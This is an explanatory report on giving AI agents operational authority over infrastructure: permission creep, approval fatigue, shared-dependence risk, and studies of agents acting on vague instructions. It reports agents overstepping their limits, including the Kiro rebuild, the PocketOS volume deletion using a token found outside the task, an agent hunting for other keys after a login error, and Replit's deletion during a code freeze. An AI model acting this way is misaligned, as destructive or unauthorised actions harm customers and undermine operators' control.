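# Giving AI agents operational authority over infrastructure, and the system-wide risks that follow

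## What does it mean to give an AI agent operational authority?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that software runs in a loop so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. It can look something up, run a command, check the result and try again, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Organisations now use agents on live computer systems, where the agents restart servers, change configurations, release code and sometimes delete data. An agent has operational authority when it has both standing permission and the technical means to make such changes. Without that authority, it can only advise a person who has it.

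Engineers automated much of this work long before language models existed, mostly with scripts. A script runs the same commands every time, and anyone can read it in advance. An agent chooses its commands as it works. Microsoft advertises this as the advantage of its Azure SRE Agent, a product for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart one time and extra capacity another, depending on what it finds. This flexibility also means that nobody can list beforehand every command the agent will run.

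### The loop and the parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Australian research body Gradient Institute, defines an agent as a system that repeats three steps: it plans how to make progress on its task, acts through the tools available to it, and observes the outcome. "Plans" here means that the system produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person.

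The model does the planning, but it can only produce text. A second component, the harness, turns that text into actions and returns the outcomes to the model as new input. The harness can also hold approval checkpoints, where the loop pauses until a person agrees. Reid and colleagues use the word scaffold for the additional software that gives the model particular tools, a memory, or access to outside services. To change anything on a real system, the tools also need credentials, meaning the keys and accounts they use to log in. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, security guidance written jointly in 2026 by cyber agencies from five countries, accordingly counts execution privileges among an agent's basic attributes.

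When an agent restarts a server, for example, the model first outputs the command. The harness checks whether the command needs approval and, if not, passes it to a tool. The tool sends it to the cloud provider with the agent's credential, and the provider checks whether that credential allows restarts on that server. If it does, the provider carries out the command and the harness returns the result to the model. The approval check and the credential check are the two points that can stop a mistaken command before it affects the server, and both depend on settings that people choose.

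### Capability, autonomy and authority

Calling an AI agent "powerful" can refer to its capability, its autonomy or its authority. Capability is what the agent can accomplish when nothing restrains it, and it comes mainly from the model. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without asking, which the harness settings determine. Authority is what the agent may change, which depends on its credentials. Even a mediocre model can take down a server if it has an administrator's password, whereas a brilliant model with read-only access cannot. The three also change at different times. When a supplier replaces the model with a better one, capability jumps but the permissions stay the same, even if an administrator chose them with the older model in mind.

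Microsoft builds part of this distinction into its Azure agent. "Run modes" control whether the agent asks before it acts, and permissions control whether it can reach a resource at all. The agent needs to satisfy both conditions. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents in network and cloud operations, make the idea more formal. In slightly simplified notation, they describe level *k* of autonomy as

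Aₖ = (Rₖ, Wₖ, Gₖ)

where R is the set of tools that only read, W the set of tools that can change something, and G the set of gates, meaning checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as an approval or a test of the change on a small part of the system. On this definition, two agents with identical write tools sit at different levels if one of them must pass a gate and the other need not. The definition also makes "how autonomous is it?" a question that an outsider can answer by inspecting the configuration, without any judgement about how clever the model is.

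How much a permission matters depends on the damage a mistake could do. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much one action or failed component can harm. In Azure, for example, an administrator can give the agent access to a single resource, a group of resources, or a whole subscription, the account-level container that may hold everything a department runs. Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource and reserving subscription-wide write access for development and testing. It helps to consider blast radius separately from reversibility, which is whether anyone can restore the earlier state and how fast, although *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one variable. A bad configuration change may reach every customer and still take only a minute to undo, whereas deleting a small firm's only backup affects few people but is permanent.

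### One server fault, five levels of authority

An example from Microsoft can illustrate the lowest level of operational authority. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a web service called prod-api.

The agent can read logs and monitoring data without approval. It finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours, with no recent software release to explain it. The likely error at this level of authority is a wrong diagnosis. Nothing changes until the engineer on call acts, so the engineer can catch the error by checking the diagnosis first.

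**Propose a fix.** The agent recommends a restart and adds that a restart fixed a similar fault in January. The engineer then opens the management console, finds the service, confirms the choice and waits. Microsoft treats these ten minutes as wasted time, and most engineers working at four in the morning would agree, but the steps also give the engineer several chances to notice that this is the wrong server.

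**Fix after approval.** Now the agent posts its evidence with two buttons, Approve and Deny, and performs the restart itself once someone clicks Approve. An administrator can still stop the error, but sees the fault mainly through the agent's summary and may decide without knowing something the summary left out. The Ops Agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also waits for approval after proposing the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing the change. In Azure, however, Microsoft shows the buttons only for infrastructure operations, and the agent sends emails or chat messages without asking unless the customer adds a rule.

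**Fix and report.** In autonomous mode, the agent restarts prod-api, confirms that memory has fallen to 42%, and leaves a report for the morning. Only automatic limits can prevent a mistake at this point, and people can only clean up afterward. These limits stop a command if the agent lacks permission, if someone has locked the resource against changes, or if the product blocks that type of command (the Azure agent runs no delete commands). A needless restart causes perhaps a minute of downtime, but other permitted commands, such as reconfiguring a service that many others depend on, could do far more damage.

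Within those limits, the outcome depends on whether the agent picks the right target and does no more than the task requires. To test this, Ji and colleagues took 69 routine operations tasks, kept the environment and the correct action fixed, and varied only the wording of the instruction: how clearly it named the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it placed the work on a contained system or a shared production system. They gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of agent and model with confirmations switched off, and an automatic check compared the state of the system before and after. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which the agents acted, depending on the combination, they changed the wrong object, exceeded the necessary scope, or did both. Wording that signalled a large blast radius hardly made them less likely to act. The researchers made most of the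 instructions vague on purpose, so the rate does not carry over to ordinary work. The weak effect of the blast-radius wording is more worrying, because a careful engineer slows down at that signal.

**Grant permissions to other agents.** The Azure agent can run the command that assigns roles to other accounts, provided that its own account has the right to use it. Suppose the agent traces the memory fault to a database and gives a separate database agent write access to make the repair. If the diagnosis is wrong, the database agent still has that access after prod-api recovers, although no person chose to grant it. To stop the error, somebody has to discover the grant, revoke it, and find out what the database agent did in the meantime.

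Bilal and colleagues, who drew on 185 sources, found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations, execute fixes within limits, or run continuously without a person in the loop. Suppliers already sell agents with several of these higher levels of authority.

### What agents control in late 2026

The clearest record of agents gaining authority comes from cloud operations, where suppliers publish detailed manuals. According to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its DevOps Agent entered public preview on December 2, 2025, and became generally available on March 31, 2026. At that point it investigated incidents and recommended fixes. On June 23 AWS created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made set of elevated permissions for changes that an operator has approved. AWS's *Document history* lists the later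 steps. In late August AWS documented how an operator can direct the agent to act on cloud accounts. On November 19 it added instructions for connecting an entire organisation's accounts at once, and a day later it extended the actions to outside services such as GitHub, which stores code, and PagerDuty, which alerts engineers. On December 2 it added repair plans that run in stages. In about a year, the agent went from recommending fixes to being able to make changes across all of a company's cloud accounts and in some outside services.

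AWS still requires human approval. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* reports from Amazon's manual that the elevated permissions are an upper limit, and that each approval issues credentials only for the approved operation. Microsoft leaves more to the customer. Its Azure agent starts with read-only access and, by default, asks before changing infrastructure. But new incident response plans are autonomous by default, even though Microsoft recommends requiring approval for incidents on production systems. An administrator who grants write access and accepts the default for a new plan therefore gets the setting Microsoft advises against for production systems. Microsoft says the Azure agent can also gather evidence from connected Amazon and Google clouds, so a single agent's reach can cross suppliers.

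Manuals establish what a product allows, but not how many customers allow it. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses still have a person review critical decisions, and that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation. AWS responded on December 1 with a preview of Greenlight, a service meant to prove mathematically that an agent will stay within rules the customer has written. If customers trust these proofs, they will lose one of the main reasons for human review, although the proofs cannot establish whether the customer wrote the right rules.

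In software delivery, the agents' output reaches live systems one step later, when the company releases the code. Stripe's *Minions* reports that the payments company merges more than 1,300 code changes a week that agents wrote entirely and people reviewed. StrongDM's rules, described in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), forbid people to write or review code. They write specifications and test scenarios instead. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that StrongDM makes access-management and security software, so an undetected flaw could weaken the controls on its customers' systems.

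The evidence for finance, telecoms and energy is weaker. Stripe's agents maintain code that supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year (InfoQ, 2026), but authority to write payment software is different from authority to move money. Reid and colleagues consulted people from insurance and financial services and found that regulated organisations tend to give customer-facing agents narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a fixed handbook. In telecoms, Bilal and colleagues reviewed many systems for network operation, but research prototypes do not show what any telephone company has deployed. The evidence for energy is mostly the opening statement of the five-country guidance that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The statement names no grid operator and gives no count, and the same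 agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues found that companies had several agents but were not building linked systems of them, except in coding tools, where a lead agent often hands pieces of work to subordinate agents. They based this finding on consultations with a selection of firms (they thank ten people for advice on industry practice) and call it a snapshot. AWS now lets one team's agent lead an investigation and call in other teams' agents, and it supports protocols through which other makers' agents can take part. The finding may well still hold, because the availability of these features doesn't show that companies are using them.

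This is less reassuring than it sounds, though. Reid and colleagues also noticed that productivity agents working for different people can come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases without anyone planning it. Two agents that administer services on the same cloud or run on the same model have something in common even if they never exchange messages.

### How authority grows without a decision to extend it

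In practice, AI agents accumulate authority as a by-product of other decisions, so an organisation may not know everything its agents are allowed to change, even though someone must have granted each permission.

Inherited credentials are one cause. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that when an administrator adds a group of resources to the Azure agent's scope, the agent's own account automatically receives its roles on that group. The administrator may only have wanted the agent to look at one more service. When withdrawing access this way, the administrator can remove only the entire group, not individual permissions. If the agent's account lacks a permission, the agent can also ask to use an administrator's permissions. In a deep investigation, it then uses them for every operation in that task, according to Microsoft, so one approval covers actions the administrator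 has not yet seen. Some agents seek further access without asking. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, records a case in which an agent met a login error and began to search configuration files for other keys that might work.

Permissions also outlast the circumstances in which someone approved them. The five-country guidance gives an invented example. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle procurement, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The company had decided only what the agent could do, and circumstances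 then changed without anyone deciding that a minor tool should be able to approve payments.

People also develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread, when requests come constantly and are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. That article dates from around March, when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a feature that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. By August the share had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

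A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own systems may do better. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it offers the automatic check as the replacement. But even if real users refused three times as often, they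 would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Users also turn off the prompts permanently. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. Each of these choices moves an agent from "fix after approval" to "fix and report", though the user probably thinks of it as removing a nuisance. Microsoft recommends a similar change as policy, advising users to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it act alone in situations where they consistently approve. This is sensible if users judge each proposal carefully, but if they approve out of fatigue, a month of consistent approval is weak evidence that the agent was right.

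The automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Catch rates also don't show whether reviewers miss the same things. A thousand tired engineers overlook different things on different days, but if they all rely on one automatic reviewer, it can miss the same kind of dangerous command for all of them.

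### Ecosystem-level risk

Ecosystem-level risk is risk that arises from many agents and organisations together and that nobody can detect by testing any one of them. Reid and colleagues attribute this to the fact that failures of interacting agents do not decompose into failures of individual agents. Suppose several hundred companies each run an agent like the one that restarted prod-api, and each company has tested its own agent thoroughly. Problems can still affect them in three ways.

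Shared dependence means that the agents rely on the same cloud, software or model, and therefore fail together. For example, if a cloud provider introduces a new format for memory data and the agents' shared model misreads it, hundreds of agents may restart healthy servers at the same moment, without having influenced one another. Each company sees a small fault of its own, and only someone who can look across companies can tell that it is the same fault.

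Interactions between agents can cause problems even when no agent is flawed. When a service that all the companies use slows down, each agent may reasonably request more capacity. The combined requests slow the service further, and the agents respond again. Each agent would pass its test because it was tested alone.

A single error can spread from one agent to another. For example, an agent writes a wrong diagnosis into an incident record, a second agent at a supplier treats the record as fact and changes a setting, and a third reacts to the effects of that change. The five-country guidance includes a similar scenario, in which agents under strain produce false outputs and downstream agents accept them as true. A person who investigates may find that the agent that did the visible damage followed its instructions correctly but had received wrong information.

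## How do agents damage systems they are allowed to change?

An AI agent with a working credential and a task that leaves some room for interpretation can do serious damage before it affects any other agent. This can happen even if no attacker tricks it and nobody gives it a foolish instruction. In the two best-known incidents of the past year, an agent tried to fix a problem by deleting something, and the cloud software carried out the command.

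### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), published in the Financial Times, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

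That plan resembles an ordinary repair method. Cloud engineers usually describe an environment in a written template so that they can delete a broken copy and build a new one. This is often the quickest repair in a test environment, but in production, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, describes Kiro's action as this kind of teardown and replacement.

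In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the cause was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an account can take on), and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The company stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorization by default, and that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

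The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the newspaper's sources explained why Kiro issued a delete command and Amazon explained why the command succeeded. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not deny that Kiro was at work or that it deleted the environment. A mistaken command normally has to get past an approval check and a credential check. By Amazon's account, the credential check failed because the role allowed too much. The approval check did not stop the command either, since engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, according to a senior AWS employee whom GeekWire quoted from the original report. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it also saw the lack of a second reviewer as a weakness. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

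The main disagreement is over the label "user error". Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that does not establish whether an engineer would have chosen to do so on a live service. Amazon's postmortem is internal, so outsiders cannot check what Kiro was supposed to fix or whether a rebuild was defensible.

The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about where in the company a second incident happened. The Financial Times counted at least two AWS outages involving AI tools. Amazon called it "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon.

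### The disputed outages in Amazon's shop

Three weeks later, Amazon published another rebuttal, this time about its retail website. On March 2, 2026, shoppers saw incorrect delivery times when they added items to their carts. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders as a result, according to Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, and an internal review named Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the primary contributors. In a separate outage early that month, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon attributed this outage to "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026).

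Amazon's retail engineers then met to discuss the outages. A briefing note mentioned a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions (cited in Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026).

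Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is compatible with Business Insider's report if both refer to the same incident. On this account, the tool had no operational authority, because it gave advice and a person made the change, so the case provides little evidence about agents that act by themselves. It does show that people will not always catch bad advice from an AI tool, and AWS relies on a person to catch it when its own DevOps Agent proposes a repair.

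Amazon's remedy is also in dispute. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers need two reviews before they deploy a change. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the two reviews apply to every change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

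### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The most direct account is founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.

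The agent found a credential that did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway. It needed a token, which works like a password for software, and it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway did not limit what a token could do, so it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and in nine seconds Railway deleted the volume along with its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

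PocketOS had never given the agent permission to touch production. The leftover token made it technically possible, and Railway's software could not detect that the request went beyond the task. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. The Daily WTF, a site about software mistakes, also faults PocketOS for leaving the token where the agent could use it.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails, because the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway said the company later recovered all the data. He also explained that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard, which people normally use, had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface,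 which software uses, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This "confession" is weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the command. The claim about violated principles can be partly checked, because the agent quoted a rule against destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's code history. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of this rule but not its wording.

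An explicit rule may not be enough to stop an agent from doing damage. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives during a declared "code and action freeze", which prohibited changes but did not block them, Fortune (2025) reported.

### What agents do when an instruction is vague

We cannot tell from incidents like these which part of a situation leads an agent to overstep, because too much differs between cases. Ji and colleagues designed UnderspecBench, the experiment with 69 operations tasks described earlier, to separate the possible causes. They based each task on a documented incident, a known software flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. Some tasks draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017, which did not involve an AI agent.

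Each task has 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four levels of precision about the target, and two levels of blast radius. The instructions that are most precise about the target name a unique object, while the vaguest use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit.

The automatic check covered two kinds of error. In a wrong-target error, the agent changed an object other than the intended one. In an over-scope error, it did more than the task required, for example by using a command that deletes a whole group of files when the user wanted only one deleted. A run counts as an overstep in the table if it contains at least one of these errors.

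| Agent and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs with an action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

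The paper's abstract gives 55.8–67.8% as the share of all runs in which agents crossed a boundary, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. The share of all runs was 27.0–46.3%, which is still high. The denominator also changes which agent looks worst. DeepSeek-v4 had one of the lowest rates once it acted, but it acted so often and asked so rarely that it overstepped in more runs than any other configuration.

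Vague targets caused the most errors. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share where it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Wrong-target errors rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible target from what they could see and acted on it without checking. Vagueness about the intended action mattered less, reducing fully correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. An agent can often work out what "clean up" means if the instruction identifies the folder.

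Blast radius had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording placed the work on a contained system and in 64.0% when it placed the same work on a shared or production system. The quality of their actions did not change either. Ji and colleagues reasonably suggest that agents did not ask more questions because a warning about consequences, unlike a missing target, gives them no particular fact to ask for. When the target is missing, an agent can ask an obvious question such as "which of these three branches?"

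The rate of over-scope errors also varied by type of system. They occurred in 14.4–37.6% of runs on tasks that change one limited object, such as a code branch or a build file, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. In these last two areas, a single setting often controls many services, so an agent can choose a local target that looks sensible and still change how the other services behave. The infrastructure figure is rough because it is based on only a handful of tasks.

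The setup limits how far these results apply to real operations. Ji and colleagues ran the agents in isolated containers, with real versions of simple tools such as git and imitations of heavier ones, including those that manage clusters of servers. The imitations reproduce the real tools' commands and error messages, so the tests can show that an agent restarted the wrong service, but not how far the damage would have spread. The agents also lacked surrounding information, such as a team's chat history, that might have shown them which service the user meant.

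The experiment ran with confirmations switched off, so its results apply only to agents in "fix and report" mode. A person approving each command would have stopped some of the errors, though approval fatigue would have reduced that number. Ji and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, not a prediction of incident rates. They also used small models, such as Haiku 4.5, and much stronger ones are available in late 2026. Stronger models may well guess more accurately or ask more often. But the agent at PocketOS ran on a flagship model and still guessed, so capability alone is unlikely to remove the problem.

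### Acting without repairing

Agents can also fail when they find the right target. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a running online service and repeatedly introduced faults into it. Earlier tests mostly gave an agent one fault at a time and told it that something was wrong. Tian and colleagues cite results showing that the best agents repair up to 78.5% of faults under those conditions. An on-call engineer has a harder job because several things break at once and the only sign is a stream of alerts.

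The researchers used three demonstration applications, with 11, 20 and 41 small services. In each run they introduced about sixty faults over an hour, at an increasing pace, and watched for another thirty minutes. Some faults came from code changes that had passed the usual tests, as real bugs often do. The researchers removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and about six were active at any time. Every two minutes the agent received the full history of alerts and had 110 seconds to investigate and act. It could restart services, add capacity, undo a release, change configurations or rewrite code.

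The score gives credit for three steps. For each fault, let *a* be 1 if the agent links the right alerts to an incident, *b* be 1 if it names the responsible service and component, and *c* be 1 if its repair works while the fault is still active. Each is 0 otherwise. The fault then earns

(*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

so a correct diagnosis counts only if the alerts were right, and a repair counts only if both earlier steps were. The final score is the average over all faults, out of 100, and it is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation such as deleting the whole application.

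Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which used a language model. Keep-agent scored highest, with 41.3. Runbook, a fixed list of rules that uses no AI, came second with 33.5. Even these scores overstate how well the methods repair faults. One agent, ORBIT, scored 25.6 purely by sorting alerts correctly, without changing the system. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three steps, and it did so for one fault out of 57 in one run and two out of 59 in another.

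Most of the agents did act, however. The agent that used ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions when it ran on the model Kimi K2.5, and 44 of them targeted a service with an active fault that nobody ever repaired. The same was true of 28 of the 30 actions taken by the agent OpenSRE. These agents usually found the right service but applied a fix that did not work. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, then tried two ineffective configuration changes and a patch that the test system rejected before undoing the faulty release, two minutes before the researchers removed the fault anyway. Of Keep-agent's 69 actions, 46% did not target an active fault at all.

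Useless actions can harm a live service because restarts interrupt users and unnecessary changes make the next diagnosis harder. Tian and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the number of failed or slow requests with the number in a run without an agent. With Kimi K2.5, four methods increased the number by 24–51%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four reduced it by 6–23%. These figures are probably noisy. ORBIT changed nothing, so it should have matched the run without an agent, but it had 7% fewer failed or slow requests on Kimi K2.5. Another agent, OpsMem, had 24% more after taking only five actions in three runs. The comparison therefore does not establish that agents made the services worse, but it provides little evidence that they reliably improved them.

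The workload was deliberately extreme, and a human engineer facing sixty faults in an hour would miss most of them too. When the researchers introduced only five faults and left them in place until the end of the run, the ReAct agent repaired half of them. With ten faults, it repaired 18% and acted on more than half without repairing them. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so load may not explain the whole drop. The researchers chose inexpensive models because a company has to process alerts all day. A stronger model would probably score higher.

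No agent attempted a forbidden operation in any of the compared runs. But ReAct directed 22% of its actions outside the services related to the incident it was handling, and 35% when it used the second model. A list of banned commands would not have stopped these actions, because they were all permitted.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often agents damage the systems they operate, or whether they do so more often than people. Public incident records cannot settle this, partly because their entries are unreliable. The OECD runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) lists "at least two outages" at AWS, which Amazon disputes. It also refers to "unauthorized changes", but the original sources said that engineers had allowed Kiro, the coding tool, to make them. Another entry, *AI Coding Agent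 Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, but Railway recovered the data.

The selection of incidents is also skewed in both directions. Journalists have more reason to write about an AI agent that deletes a database than about an administrator who does the same, but companies can keep small failures to themselves. The Kiro outage became public two months later, and only because employees talked to a newspaper.

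Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often agents' changes cause harm, because it would leave out the harmless ones. Suppose a company's engineers make 1,000 changes a month and one in 500 causes an outage, while its agents make 10,000 changes and one in 1,000 does. The agents cause ten outages a month and the engineers two, although each change by an agent is half as likely to cause one. A fair comparison would also need to account for the difficulty of the tasks, because a company may give its agents the easy work, and for the severity of each outage.

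In October 2025, a bug in conventional automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, according to Engadget. No AI agent was involved, and the outage did far more damage than the Kiro outage. Amazon could test its claim that a manual action could have caused the Kiro outage by using its own records to compare how often changes made by agents and by engineers went wrong. UnderspecBench and SRE-Marathon counted every run and every fault, so they can measure how often agents fail, but neither gave the same tasks to human engineers.

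## What happens when many agents rely on the same infrastructure?

Many AI agents depend on the same suppliers, so they can fail together even if none of them makes a mistake. To restart prod-api, for example, the agent needed a model to choose the command and a tool protocol (a shared standard for connecting models to tools) to pass it on. It also needed a naming service to find the server's network address, an identity service to check the agent's credential, and a working cloud region (the group of data centres where the server runs). The server's own operating system and software libraries had to work too. A hundred companies with similar agents may use the same supplier for several of these components.

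*SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), counts all of these layers as part of the AI supply chain. It warns that an attack on this chain can create common-mode risk across otherwise unrelated organisations, which is the risk that a single cause makes several components fail at once. An accident at a supplier can have the same effect.

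### What can go wrong in each layer

A shared layer can stop working, change, or turn out to have a security flaw.

| Shared layer | It stops | It changes | Someone finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | Agents go down together with the services they look after | New limits make familiar commands fail | An attacker may reach many customers through one provider |
| Identity and naming services | Agents cannot log in or find servers that still work | A new default gives agents more or less access | An attacker may forge logins that many companies accept |
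| Operating systems and libraries | Machines crash or do not start | An update alters the output that agents read | An attacker can run code on every machine without the repair |
| Tool protocols | Agents can plan but not act | Agents use a tool differently because its description is new | A malicious tool may feed instructions to any agent that connects |
| Model provider | Agents cannot plan | Agents respond differently to the same situation | A trick that works on one agent probably works on the others |

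People usually notice quickly when a supplier stops working, but a change in what it supplies is harder to detect because the agents keep running. In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, the same agent software asked the user questions far more often with some models than with others. If a provider replaces one model with another, its customers' agents could therefore start asking much less often, even if the customers have changed no settings.

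A security flaw does no direct harm until someone exploits it, which gives the supplier time to prepare a fix. Customers sometimes shut their systems down while they wait for it, so a flaw can cause a widespread outage without a successful attack.

Companies may not know which layers of infrastructure they share. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model often passes through several firms before it reaches the company that uses it, and that knowledge of its risks tends to stay with those firms, most likely for commercial reasons. A company that buys agents from two vendors might not realise that both run on the same model.

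### One hundred firms on one platform

Companies share infrastructure mainly because a large supplier can run it better than they can. Suppose one hundred firms each run their own system, each system is down 1% of the time, and the failures are independent. The firms then move to a shared platform that is down only 0.2% of the time.

| | Separate systems | Shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime for each firm | 88 hours a year | 18 hours a year |
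| At least 5 firms down at once | 30 hours a year | 18 hours a year |
| At least 10 firms down at once | about 2 seconds a year | 18 hours a year |
| All 100 firms down at once | practically never | 18 hours a year |

If one hundred firms run separate systems that fail independently and are each down 1% of the time, moving them all to one shared system that is down 0.2% of the time cuts average downtime fivefold. But it also raises the chance that all one hundred firms are down at a given moment from 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, to 0.2%.

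Whether this is a good trade depends on how harm grows with the number of firms that are down. A hospital that loses its systems can send patients to the next one, unless every hospital in the region has the same problem. Technicians who could help a few firms cannot help a hundred at once. If harm is proportional to the number of firms down, the shared platform causes one-fifth as much harm on average as separate systems. If harm grows with the square of that number, the platform causes ten times as much, because the average of the square is about 2 for the separate systems and 20 for the platform. The two options break even when harm grows as roughly the 1.4 power of the number of firms down, so harm needs to grow only somewhat faster than that number for the shared platform to lose its advantage.

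An individual firm has little reason to take the risk of simultaneous failures into account. If it left the platform, its own downtime would rise from 18 hours a year to 88, while most of the benefit from reducing that risk would go to everyone else.

The example makes separate systems look safer than they are, though, because it assumes that they fail independently. In practice, firms that run their own servers often use the same operating system and libraries. The example also leaves out repairs. A single repair to a shared platform can protect everyone on it, whereas one hundred firms with different systems need one hundred repairs, and some of those firms have no one who can make them.

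### CrowdStrike and PHP

Two incidents with widely used conventional software show how this works in practice. AI agents did not cause either of them.

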